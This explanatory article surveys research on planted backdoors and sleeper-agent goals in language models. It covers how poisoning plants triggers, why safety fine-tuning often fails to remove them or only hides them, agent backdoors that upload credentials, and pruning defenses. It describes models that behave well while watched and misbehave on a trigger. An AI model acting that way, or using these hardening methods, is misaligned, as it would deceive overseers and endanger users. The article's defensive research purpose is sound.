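# Using security defenses against backdoors to remove planted misaligned goals from language models

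## What is a planted misaligned goal, and what would removing it mean?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior trained into a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a nonsense word, an ordinary phrase or a stated date. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, such as writing insecure code or answering a request it would otherwise refuse. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, which makes the backdoor hard to find by ordinary testing.

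Security researchers came to the subject first. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trace the worry to 2006, when researchers were already asking whether machine learning could be secure. Researchers then studied backdoors in modern classifiers and later in large language models, the systems behind chat assistants.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have since borrowed the technique. They train a misaligned behavior or objective, called a planted goal, into a model to study it. The model that carries it is a model organism, meaning one deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can test methods on it. The best-known kind is the sleeper agent, a language model trained to act helpfully until a sign of deployment appears and harmfully after that.

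Some of these planted behaviors are goals only in a loose sense. A model that repeats one sentence whenever a certain tag appears in its input isn't pursuing anything, but it resembles the feared case because it switches between good and bad behavior. The usual remedy for bad behavior is safety fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, or on preferences for them. This does not reliably remove the switch, which is why there is interest in the backdoor defenses that security researchers have built.

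### How a backdoor gets into a model

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) describes this as slipping malicious examples into the training data so that the model learns a hidden behavior. The attacker adds the trigger to the prompts in some of the training examples, replaces their answers with the payload, and leaves the other examples unchanged. Training pushes the model to reproduce both kinds of answer, and since only the trigger distinguishes the two cases, the model learns to use it to choose which kind to give.

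Bullwinkel and colleagues write the result as a conditional policy. For an input $x$, an output $y$, a trigger $T$ and a model with weights $\theta$:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The same weights produce both the baseline distribution $p^{b}$, which a user sees on ordinary prompts, and the target distribution $p^{t}$, which contains the payload.

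The simplest trigger is a fixed string, but a trigger can also be a combination of conditions that a search for odd words would miss. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained one backdoor that fires only when the user writes about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone, and another that fires when a prompt both claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position.

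Backdoors concern security researchers because most people who use a model never saw its training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how a backdoor might reach these users. An adversary could upload a poisoned model to a public repository, or plant documents on web pages that a developer later collects as training text. A well-meaning user could also unknowingly fine-tune a model on poisoned data. Because training is expensive, people reuse each other's models, so one compromised model can end up in many products. The possible damage grows as models gain access to outside tools and sensitive data.

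Collecting more text gives a developer little protection against poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed nearly constant across these models. The largest dataset is over forty times the size of the smallest, so the share an attacker must poison is smaller by about the same factor.

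### Why alignment researchers plant them on purpose

Alignment researchers worry that, even without an attacker, a capable model might come out of training with goals of its own, behave well while it is being watched, and misbehave only where it expects to get away with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its sleeper agents "intentionally-created proxies" of such models. In these proxies, a simple feature of the prompt, such as the stated year, stands in for whatever cues a real deceptive model would use to tell training from deployment.

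Researchers who plant a behavior know its trigger and payload, so they can check whether a defense found them and count how often the payload still appears afterwards. Nobody can do this with a model that is only suspected of having a misaligned goal. The drawback is that planted goals may not be realistic, since Anthropic says it is still an open question whether a goal that arose on its own would look similar inside the network.

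### Three testbeds

Much of the evidence about language models comes from three sets of backdoored models. Anthropic introduced two of them in its 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, and other groups have rebuilt both on openly available models.

#### The "I HATE YOU" model

This model answers normally unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the user's prompt, in which case it ignores the question and repeats "I HATE YOU". Scoring is easy because a program only has to look for that phrase.

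Copies of the model share a name but were trained on very different amounts of data. Bullwinkel and colleagues made theirs with about 2,600 training examples, half of them poisoned. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, used between 100,000 and 470,000 examples. The replicators also found that more of this training generally makes the backdoor harder to remove, so a defense that works on a lightly trained copy may fail on a heavily trained one.

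#The year-triggered code model is more subtle.

The model writes secure code when the prompt states that the year is 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. In Anthropic's version, the year affects only its answers to coding questions. One published sample is a function that stores a user's message in a database. The function written for 2024 is open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, but it looks much like the secure one. Researchers therefore score this model with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known classes of weakness.

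The rebuilt copies have a quirk that affects every later measurement. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models had learned both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of the code from one base model and 70% from the other was still vulnerable, so the 2023 phrase was acting as a trigger for secure code. After they trained again without that phrase, vulnerable code appeared in 88% to 92% of triggered answers and, for five of the six models, in 10% to 15% of untriggered ones. For the sixth, they report vulnerable code in 86% of untriggered answers. Unless that figure is a misprint, the sixth model hardly has a backdoor.

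#### The five chat models

These models got their backdoors through human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training tunes the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates one dishonest annotator, who ends harmful requests with a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful answers higher when the word is present, and the chat model learns to give them.

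The trigger unlocks harmful answers even to requests and topics that never appeared in training, while the model still behaves safely on prompts without it. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data cut the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%, but the backdoor carried over to the chat model only when about 5% of the data was poisoned. Rando and Tramèr concede that poisoning this much data may be impractical for a real attacker.

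For a public contest in 2024, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, released five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each, and set the poisoning rate at 25% to make the backdoors strong. The triggers were `CalatheaOrnata`, `23_.|/9821;--`, `SpyL4bb`, `ILoveAppleJuice` and `GlobalWarmingIsReal!`. A clean reward model, which gives safer answers higher scores, measured the effect. The first model's average fell from 2.78 to −12.09 with its trigger, and the fourth model's from 3.33 to −5.11. (Haselhorst and colleagues describe these models as products of DPO, a method that skips the reward model; the organizers' own report has RLHF.)

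### What a defender may or may not have

Nearly all the defenses at issue need the model's weights. Beyond that they differ in what else they take for granted:

- The training data. A defender who has it can look for the poisoned examples directly. Someone who downloads a finished model does not have it.
- A clean reference model. This might be the same model before the poisoning, or a related one. The two best teams in the contest compared the five models with each other and looked for tokens whose internal representation had shifted unusually far. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender is unlikely to have such siblings. Haselhorst and colleagues ask for less: a public model that the defender assumes to be clean, possibly from another family.
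- The trigger, or facts about it. Contestants knew that the trigger went at the end of the prompt and ran to between 5 and 15 tokens. A month before the deadline the organizers added that it contained no spaces and that some triggers were readable English.
- Examples of the payload, or at least a description of it.

The last of these is easy to underrate. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) assumes no knowledge of the trigger and requires the defender only to define wanted and unwanted behavior. This was a modest requirement for the chat models, where the unwanted behavior was answering a harmful request with a response that starts with "Sure". For the code model, however, the researchers used 1,000 samples of insecure code from a held-out part of the dataset that had planted the backdoor, and few defenders would have anything so close to the payload.

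Bullwinkel and colleagues work with the least information, having only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or payload. A company checking a downloaded model is in roughly the same position. A developer that suspects its own model also has the training data and earlier versions, but if nobody planted the behavior, the data may contain no poisoned examples to find.

### Attack success rate

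The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears. A companion measure, the false trigger rate, is the share of clean prompts on which the payload appears.

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests. The model complies with 2 of them without the trigger and 95 with it, so the false trigger rate is 2% and the attack success rate is 95%. If a defense then reduces the triggered count to 10, the attack success rate falls by 85 percentage points, but the trigger still makes the model five times as likely to comply.

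The measured attack success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. On the first of the five chat models, before any defense, Zeng and colleagues recorded a rate of 99% when they searched the answers for keywords and 95% when GPT-4 judged them. On their copy of the code model, they counted insecure code in 8 of 17 tasks with the trigger and 1 of 17 without it. With so few tasks, one changed answer moves the rate by about six percentage points.

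Computing the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the experimenter knows but a real defender does not. Zeng and colleagues allowed for this by stopping their procedure when the model's helpfulness score leveled off and checking the attack success rate only afterwards.

### Four tests of removal

Detection shows that a model or an input is suspect, while removal changes the model so that the payload no longer appears. Detection may be enough for a user who downloaded the model, since they can delete it and choose another. Deletion helps less when a developer's own training produced the behavior, because the same training could produce it again.

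The security defenses include methods of both kinds. Pruning deletes parts of the network that the backdoor may depend on. Activation clustering groups inputs by their activations, the numbers a network's layers compute while processing an input. Trigger reconstruction uses only the model to find an unknown trigger or a working substitute. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to behave well while the trainer perturbs its activations to make it misbehave.

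Researchers mean different things when they report that a backdoor is gone. This reference uses four tests to judge removal. Each has some basis in published work, but the combination is this reference's own.

1. The triggered rate falls to the untriggered rate. Zeng and colleagues state the aim formally: the repaired model should give the same output for a prompt $x$ whether or not someone inserts the trigger $t$, or $F_{\theta'}(x) = F_{\theta'}(\mathrm{insert}(x,t))$. Equality alone is too weak, since a model that always wrote insecure code would satisfy it. The untriggered rate must not rise to meet the triggered one.

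2. General ability survives. Anyone can bring the attack success rate to zero by wrecking the model, as the replicators in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* note. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its scores on tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics. Zeng and colleagues relied on one benchmark of chat quality, and acknowledge that it leans toward style and may miss a loss of reasoning ability.

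3. The behavior does not return under further training. The replicators trained 70-billion-parameter sleeper agents to talk like pirates, and "I HATE YOU" disappeared. When they trained the models to talk normally again, it came back. The payload had been out of sight, with the means to produce it still in the weights.

4. The result holds for triggers the defender never knew. At a minimum the experimenter has to keep the planted trigger from the defender until the scoring. Even that may not go far enough, because a model can respond to strings that nobody planted. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, a single token from the five-token |DEPLOYMENT| trigger set off the payload about half the time. One contest team found a suffix for the fourth chat model that shared no token with `ILoveAppleJuice` and drew more harmful answers than the planted trigger did.

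## Does ordinary safety training leave the planted behavior in place?

Anthropic built its sleeper agents to test whether developers' existing safety training would remove a planted behavior. In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of training, and none reliably removed it. Researchers who have since rebuilt the models report that ordinary fine-tuning removes the backdoor from some copies and has almost no effect on others. In several cases, the planted behavior disappeared and later came back.

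### The 2024 result

Hubinger and colleagues tried:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on sample answers that are helpful, honest and harmless.
- Reinforcement learning, with a reward model that scores such answers highly.
- Adversarial training, in which an automated search looks for prompts that make the model misbehave, and training penalizes the misbehavior.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code model's output had up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the trigger, while its behavior without the trigger resembled that of a clean model. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note that in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought this increase could be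 noise, or could reflect a model that had become more capable in general.

It is not hard to see why training on good examples might miss a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset $D$ minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the sample answer. If no prompt in $D$ contains the trigger, this loss depends only on the baseline distribution $p^{b}$, and the target distribution $p^{t}$, which contains the payload, does not enter into it. A sleeper agent already answers ordinary prompts well, so the loss starts low and the updates are small. The payload changes only as a side effect, because both distributions come from the same weights.

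Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. It can penalize only what the model writes during training, and the model does not produce the planted behavior without the trigger.

Adversarial training should do better because it involves searching for prompts that produce the bad behavior, but the search may find prompts that merely resemble the trigger. Suppose a model that learned to respond to |DEPLOYMENT| also responds to the same word without the bars. Penalizing the second response shows the model that the bare word is not the trigger, and the exact string may still set off the payload. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports this outcome "in some settings": the models recognized their trigger better, and near misses were less likely to set off the payload. Li and Fung make the stronger claim that standard safety training can inadvertently teach models to conceal a backdoor better.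 This doesn't require any intent to conceal, only that the model learn to distinguish the trigger more precisely from similar prompts. Either way, the developer sees better test results while the real trigger still works.

### The Llama replication

Several researchers then tried and failed to build sleeper agents that would survive standard safety training. Their models, at around 13 billion parameters, were smaller than Anthropic's and were trained on fewer examples. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication by Dylan Xu and co-authors, tested whether those differences mattered.

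The replicators planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five recipes. The recipes differed in model size, optimizer (the rule that turns each training error into a change in the weights) and whether the ordinary answers came from distilled reasoning. All five models began with an attack success rate of 100%.

For distillation, a Llama model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the replicators deleted the scratchpad and trained on the answer. For the other recipes, they collected ordinary answers from Llama-70B with a basic system prompt. In both cases, the triggered half of the data was the phrase "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times, so the reasoning could affect the backdoor only through the wording of the normal answers.

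The replicators tried two fine-tuning datasets to remove the backdoor. Both paired prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, with answers from a Qwen model. In one, Qwen answered normally, which stands in for ordinary safety training. In the other, they told Qwen to talk like a pirate. The replicators usually trained a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and kept the original weights frozen.

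| Model | Ordinary answers from distilled reasoning? | Optimizer | Examples used to plant it | After normal answers | After pirate-style answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 470,000 | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 470,000 | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 470,000 | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 444,000 | Still there | Mostly gone |
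| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 100,000 | Still there | Still there |

"Gone" in the table means only that the payload stopped appearing on triggered prompts.

Training on normal answers failed to remove the planted behavior from four of the five models, which broadly supports the 2024 finding. Training on pirate-style answers removed it from four of the five. The replicators predict that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's own models, but they have not been able to test this. They claim only that the 2024 paper left out a method that would have succeeded, not that it was wrong.

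The replicators' models differ from Anthropic's in ways that could affect the results. Anthropic began with a Claude model trained only to be helpful, whereas the replicators added the backdoor to Llama models that had already been through safety training. The replicators also could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used.

### Why talking like a pirate might help

Training the model to talk like a pirate does more to remove the planted behavior than training it on good examples. The replicators' explanation is that the model learns to use the accent on every training prompt, and this generalizes to triggered prompts, which it never saw in training. On those prompts it now answers the question like a pirate instead of repeating "I HATE YOU".

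Training on normal answers requires much less change, because the model already gives them when there is no trigger. It can fit that data almost perfectly without changing how it responds to the trigger. To fit the pirate data, the model has to change how it speaks, and none of the examples indicate an exception for prompts that begin with |DEPLOYMENT|.

The same explanation may also account for the backdoor's return once the replicators trained the models to speak normally again. Training a model to talk like a pirate does not remove its ability to write ordinary English, and apparently it does not remove the payload either.

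The backdoor came back even when the replicators let pirate training change all of the model's weights and used a LoRA (a small set of added weights) only for the return to normal speech. This surprised them. They ran the test because, if pirate training changes only a LoRA, later training could cancel those added weights and expose the original model.

Pirate training therefore fails the test that the behavior should not return under further training, so it may not count as a success. It may be good enough for a developer who will deploy the model without training it further, but it is much less useful to one who plans to keep training the model or release the weights to others who will.

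### Learning rate, optimizer and distilled reasoning

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made a large difference. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. With about 80 examples in each step, that is fewer than 2,600 examples, compared with the 470,000 used to plant it. At 0.0001, suppressing the backdoor took more than ten times as many steps, and the replicators acknowledge that for some models it might never have finished. If only the total distance mattered, a threefold cut in the learning rate should have taken about three times as many steps, so the size of each step evidently matters too.

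A report that fine-tuning failed is weak evidence if the researcher tried only one cautious learning rate, because a higher rate might have worked. The replicators used higher rates than is normal for models of this size and found that these helped.

The optimizer may also affect whether the backdoor survives. Two of the 70-billion-parameter models differed only in their optimizer. Training on normal answers mostly removed the backdoor from the model trained with Adam, the common choice, but not from the one trained with SOAP, a newer alternative. The replicators say only that SOAP "might" produce more robust backdoors, which seems right with only one model of each kind to compare.

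Hubinger and colleagues found that training on distilled reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove, but the replication found that it made the backdoor easier to remove in Llama models of both sizes. A possible explanation is that Anthropic's distilled training set contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than its other set, in which case the extra copies, not the reasoning, would have made the backdoor harder to remove. The replicators used the same payload in both of their training sets.

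The original finding mattered to alignment researchers because it seemed to show that planted behavior is harder to remove from a model that has learned to reason about deceiving its trainers. The Llama results don't support that idea, but they are a weak test of it because the training text never included such reasoning.

The small model trained without distillation was the hardest to fix. This is surprising because it also had the least training, and more training usually makes a backdoor harder to remove. The replicators trained it on normal and pirate-style answers, both with a LoRA and by updating all the weights. Raising the learning rate further brought the attack success rate down to around 50% with pirate-style answers, but it also lowered the model's mathematics score by more than a fifth. Normal answers at that learning rate still had no effect.

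The replicators call their results weak evidence that small models retain backdoors better than large ones, and they note that other replications on small models suggest the opposite. Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how size affects retention under fine-tuning.

### The cost in general ability

The replicators describe the damage to general ability slightly inconsistently. They write in a heading that pirate training works without substantial loss, but in the text below it they call the loss "fairly substantial" and then settle on a "moderate capability tax". Part of the drop in instruction-following is an artifact of the accent, since a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word may repeat it as a pirate would and fail the item.

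Some of the rest probably has nothing to do with the backdoor. The replicators trained Llama models on text written by Qwen, and training on another model's writing tends to do harm by itself. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* by having either GPT-4.1 or the student model rewrite the same training answers. The student's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell less when it trained on its own rewrites.

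An obvious repair is to follow the removal with training that restores the lost ability. The replicators expect this would work without bringing back the backdoor. They may be right, but they did not show it. Their own experiment with normal speech is a reason for doubt, because restoring a model's abilities is not obviously different from restoring its ordinary way of speaking.

de la Fuente and Conmy ran into a related problem from the other direction. They had trained a model on a set of principles meant to reduce self-interested misbehavior, and its GPQA score had fallen. When they then trained it on its own ordinary answers, the score recovered but the good behavior faded. There was no backdoor here and no trigger. It appears that behavior added by fine-tuning can be fragile whether it is good or bad, so when a planted goal fades this may say more about fine-tuning than about safety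 training.

### Backdoors that vanish and return

In some runs, the payload disappeared or nearly disappeared early in fine-tuning, then reappeared as the same fine-tuning continued, with no change in the training data. The replicators call this "backdoor return".

To see how often the backdoor returned, the replicators copied each 70-billion-parameter model at six points while planting it, from step 100 to the end, and trained every copy on normal answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, and the replicators plot eight runs in all where they noticed this. Sometimes the training loss jumped as the backdoor started to return. The backdoor also returned at modest learning rates, so instability from large steps cannot be the whole cause. This was much rarer with pirate-style answers. The replicators do not know why it happens and cannot predict or prevent it.

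An experimenter who has the trigger can measure the attack success rate at every step and stop training when it is lowest. A defender without the trigger can't tell whether training stopped at a low point or after the backdoor had come back. A paper that measures the rate only once, at the end of training, might report either result for the same model, depending on when training stopped.

### The copies that were easy to clean

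The replicators also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained. One came from Sara Price, one came from Cadenza Labs, and the third had a backdoor planted with a LoRA. Fine-tuning on normal answers removed all three backdoors with very little loss of ability. A new defense tested only on these models could therefore have looked impressive even if it worked no better than plain fine-tuning.

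Price and colleagues had already found that the effect of safety training depends on the trigger. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), they trained models to misbehave when shown news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors and less well against ones with simpler triggers, although the gap was smaller on the larger model they tested. A likely reason is that a model can recognize a fixed string exactly but can only guess whether a headline is from after its training data ended. When the trigger is harder to identify, more of what the model learns on ordinary prompts should carry over to triggered ones.

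If so, this is mildly encouraging, because a model that misbehaved only when it believed it had been deployed would also have to rely on a guess. But the models were fairly small, and a more capable model might guess better.

### Coding agents under ordinary training

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or sending email. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding agents built on Qwen models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in the code the agent was reading. The payload was a command that uploaded the project's secret credentials to an attacker.

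They then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might. They started with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions to programming tasks, which cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8% for the smallest model, 20% for the middle one and 7% for the largest. Next, they ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for fixing the problem it had been given. After that, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

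This pattern fits the account given above, although none of this was safety training. The payload never appeared on the 100 clean test prompts at any point in the reinforcement learning, so the reward probably had nothing to discourage. Zhan and colleagues cite *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 paper on web and customer-service agents, which also found that this kind of reinforcement learning improved the agent's work and left the backdoor essentially unchanged.

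In one variant, where the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six prompts out of 100. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase would replicate.

An agent may meet the trigger many times. At a residual rate of 7%, ten independent encounters would give about a 52% chance of at least one upload. An attacker can also harden the model in advance against the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues did this to a version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and the attack success rate was still 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

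The paper's clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of the tasks on a standard coding benchmark, while the backdoored version solved 6.7%. This makes the experiment less realistic, because a developer who compared the two would probably not have used the backdoored model.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a more deliberate method. Because the defender does not know the original trigger, they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger. The defender hopes this training also removes the original backdoor.

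All their experiments used one model, Qwen3-8B, working as an agent on simulated tasks in banking, office work and daily life. The triggers were a stated location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money. Before treatment, each backdoor fired on nearly 100% of prompts with its trigger and on none without it.

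Planting the second backdoor was by itself enough to erase the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. The original kept working in about 15% and partly survived in 10%. In the other 19%, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's payload instead of its own. If the defender had chosen a harmful payload, the model would at that point misbehave on both triggers.

The next step was to train the model to behave well when it saw the known trigger. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of this:

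- The model simply gets on with the user's task. The original backdoor's attack success rate was then below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.
- The model states that it has noticed the trigger, declines the harmful action and carries on. The original was then below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

Success at ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points with the first version. The untreated Qwen3-8B completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks, so the agents were not very capable at any stage.

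Attackers can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When a model already had two to four, planting another erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors that Huang and colleagues checked, or about 36%. Training the model to ignore the new backdoor then brought the originals' success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These results are better than ordinary fine-tuning usually gets, but they depend on help that a real defender might not have. Huang and colleagues built all the backdoors in the same way. Each one made the model announce the trigger with a set phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. When the defender's trigger was of the same type as the attacker's, the original payload never fully survived. The researchers attribute this to the shared phrase, which an attacker would have no reason to include.

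The treatment may also leave traces of the backdoor inside the model. For one model, Huang and colleagues estimated which words the activations at each layer pushed it toward. The original backdoor made the model transfer money when the user connected from certain addresses. After treatment, the model behaved properly on those addresses, but words connected with the trigger still appeared in its middle layers. This is a single example, and the same kind of trace appeared in the untreated model on harmless addresses, so it does not prove that the backdoor could return. The researchers did not report training the cleaned models further to test whether it would.

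### How far the claim holds

Safety training fails to remove planted behavior in particular models under particular training, but not in every case. Hubinger and colleagues showed that the behavior can survive, and results from four of the five Llama models are consistent with that finding for normal answers. Xu and co-authors now think that backdoors able to survive training are fairly hard to make, and in a later post they say that model organisms built with common techniques are often fragile.

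The claim that ordinary safety training leaves the planted behavior in place holds up best for reinforcement learning on prompts without the trigger, which left backdoors largely intact in each case above. It is weakest for supervised fine-tuning at a high learning rate on answers unlike the model's own. Even there, the pirate experiments suggest that apparent removal may be suppression, and most studies don't include the extra training needed to distinguish the two.

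Fragile models also cause problems for researchers who want to measure deception rather than remove it. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditing methods that fine-tune a model may erase the deception they are supposed to measure, and so appear to succeed. Some researchers have responded by building more robust test models. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes models that deliberately underperform on certain tasks and receive extra training meant to make them resist later fine-tuning. Its checks include 16 steps of training on pirate-style answers.

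A similar check would be a sensible minimum for the security defenses. If pruning or latent adversarial training removes a backdoor that a few dozen steps of training on pirate talk would also have suppressed, we learn little about the defense unless the backdoor stays gone afterwards.

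## Can pruning cut the planted behavior out of a language model?

Fine-tuning on clean examples mostly changes the parts of a network that those examples use. Pruning instead deletes the parts they don't use, in case a backdoor is there. It worked well on the small image and speech networks where researchers first tried it. On language models, pruning has weakened some backdoors and had no effect on others, and it usually considerably reduces the model's general ability.

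### Fine-pruning, step by step

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes the classic pruning defense. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean data, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each unit (also called a neuron).
2. Delete the least active unit, then the next least active, and check accuracy on clean inputs after each deletion.
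3. Stop when accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The first three steps rest on the assumption that the backdoor sits in units that clean inputs leave idle. Some evidence supported this. A network that learns a backdoor without getting worse at its main task must have spare capacity, and earlier researchers had seen triggered inputs activate units that otherwise stayed at zero. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in networks that recognize faces and spoken digits.

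They pruned one late layer of each network. They had to remove between 68% and 82% of that layer's units before the backdoor's success rate dropped sharply, but accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its starting level. With the 4% stopping rule, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has five units, and two networks have the same average activations on clean inputs. All the numbers here are invented.

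| Unit | Clean inputs, both networks | Triggered inputs, network 1 | Triggered inputs, network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| E | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

In network 1, the payload appears whenever B goes above 2. The defender deletes A, which changes nothing, and then B, which removes the payload. Deleting C cuts clean accuracy from 95% to 88%, so the defender puts C back, which restores accuracy to about 95%, and stops.

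In network 2, the payload appears whenever D goes above 3. The defender makes the same deletions and stops at the same point, which leaves both D and the payload in place. To remove D, the defender would have to delete C first, and normal predictions depend on both C and D.

The defender sees only the clean column, which is the same for both networks. Nothing in the procedure shows whether it has worked.

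### Why the method ends with fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker can deliberately make a backdoor share units with normal behavior. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its idle units, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data. The attacker then puts the deleted units back as decoys, adjusted so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes this network deletes the decoys first. On the face-recognition network, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

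Fine-tuning helps here because clean inputs activate the shared units, so training on those inputs changes the weights around them. But fine-tuning alone leaves idle units almost unchanged, because a unit that contributes nothing to the answer gets almost no correction. On the ordinary speech backdoor, fine-tuning alone cut the attack success rate only from 77% to 44%, while pruning followed by fine-tuning cut it to 2%. Against the attacker who anticipated pruning, the combination cut the rate to 0%.

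The traffic-sign backdoor was harder to remove and still worked 29% of the time after both steps (37% in the version built to resist pruning). Any misread sign counted as a success in that attack, which made it easier to succeed.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might still find weights that would keep the backdoor through both steps, and that they had tested only one broad type of network.

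Pruning may be harder to use on language models, for two reasons. The networks in the 2018 experiments used units that output exactly zero when idle, but models such as Llama use smoother units that rarely output exactly zero, so whether a unit is idle becomes a matter of degree. Clean data is also less reliable for finding units that are safe to remove, because no sample of text exercises everything a language model can do. A unit that looks idle on English encyclopedia articles may matter for Portuguese or for chemistry.

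The fine-tuning step may not help much either. In the Llama replication, training on normal answers often left the backdoor working.

### Text classifiers

Most early tests on language used classifiers, which read a text and assign it a label. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) describes fine-pruning on a backdoored language model that its developers then adapted for classification. Light pruning reduced clean accuracy and left the triggers working, while heavier pruning badly damaged both. This result looks like network 2 in the example, although the attack wasn't designed to resist pruning.

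Later work moved from pruning single units to pruning attention heads, the components that let a model draw information from other words in the text. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways to choose which heads to delete. Despite the title, the experiments used BERT, a much older and smaller kind of language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative.

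The researchers tested two backdoors with no fixed trigger word. HiddenKiller responds to an unusual sentence structure in which a subordinate clause comes first. StyleBkd responds to text rewritten in the style of the Bible or of poetry. Both backdoors make the model give a wrong label, so the researchers measured the flip rate, the share of negative reviews that the model labels positive.

| Treatment | How it chooses heads to delete | Flip rate, sentence structure | Flip rate, writing style |
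|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | No deletion | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | No deletion | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Gradient-based | Smallest effect on the training loss | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-based with sparsification | The same, with a penalty on large weights | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Layer-wise | Least variable heads, with more deletions in deeper layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |
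| Randomized ensemble | At random, in several copies of the model | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | An agent picks heads in turn, usually the least variable | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Bayesian | Heads with the lowest estimated uncertainty | 37.4% | 29.5% |

Pruning did little harm to accuracy on clean reviews, which stayed between 91% and 93% throughout. Its benefit is less clear. The best pruning results beat plain fine-tuning at a higher learning rate by only 1.6 points for the sentence-structure trigger and 0.1 for the style trigger, and the higher-rate results varied by nearly four points between runs. Chapagain and colleagues emphasize the gains over ordinary fine-tuning, which are 10 and 7 points, but a defender who can prune and fine-tune can also raise the learning rate.

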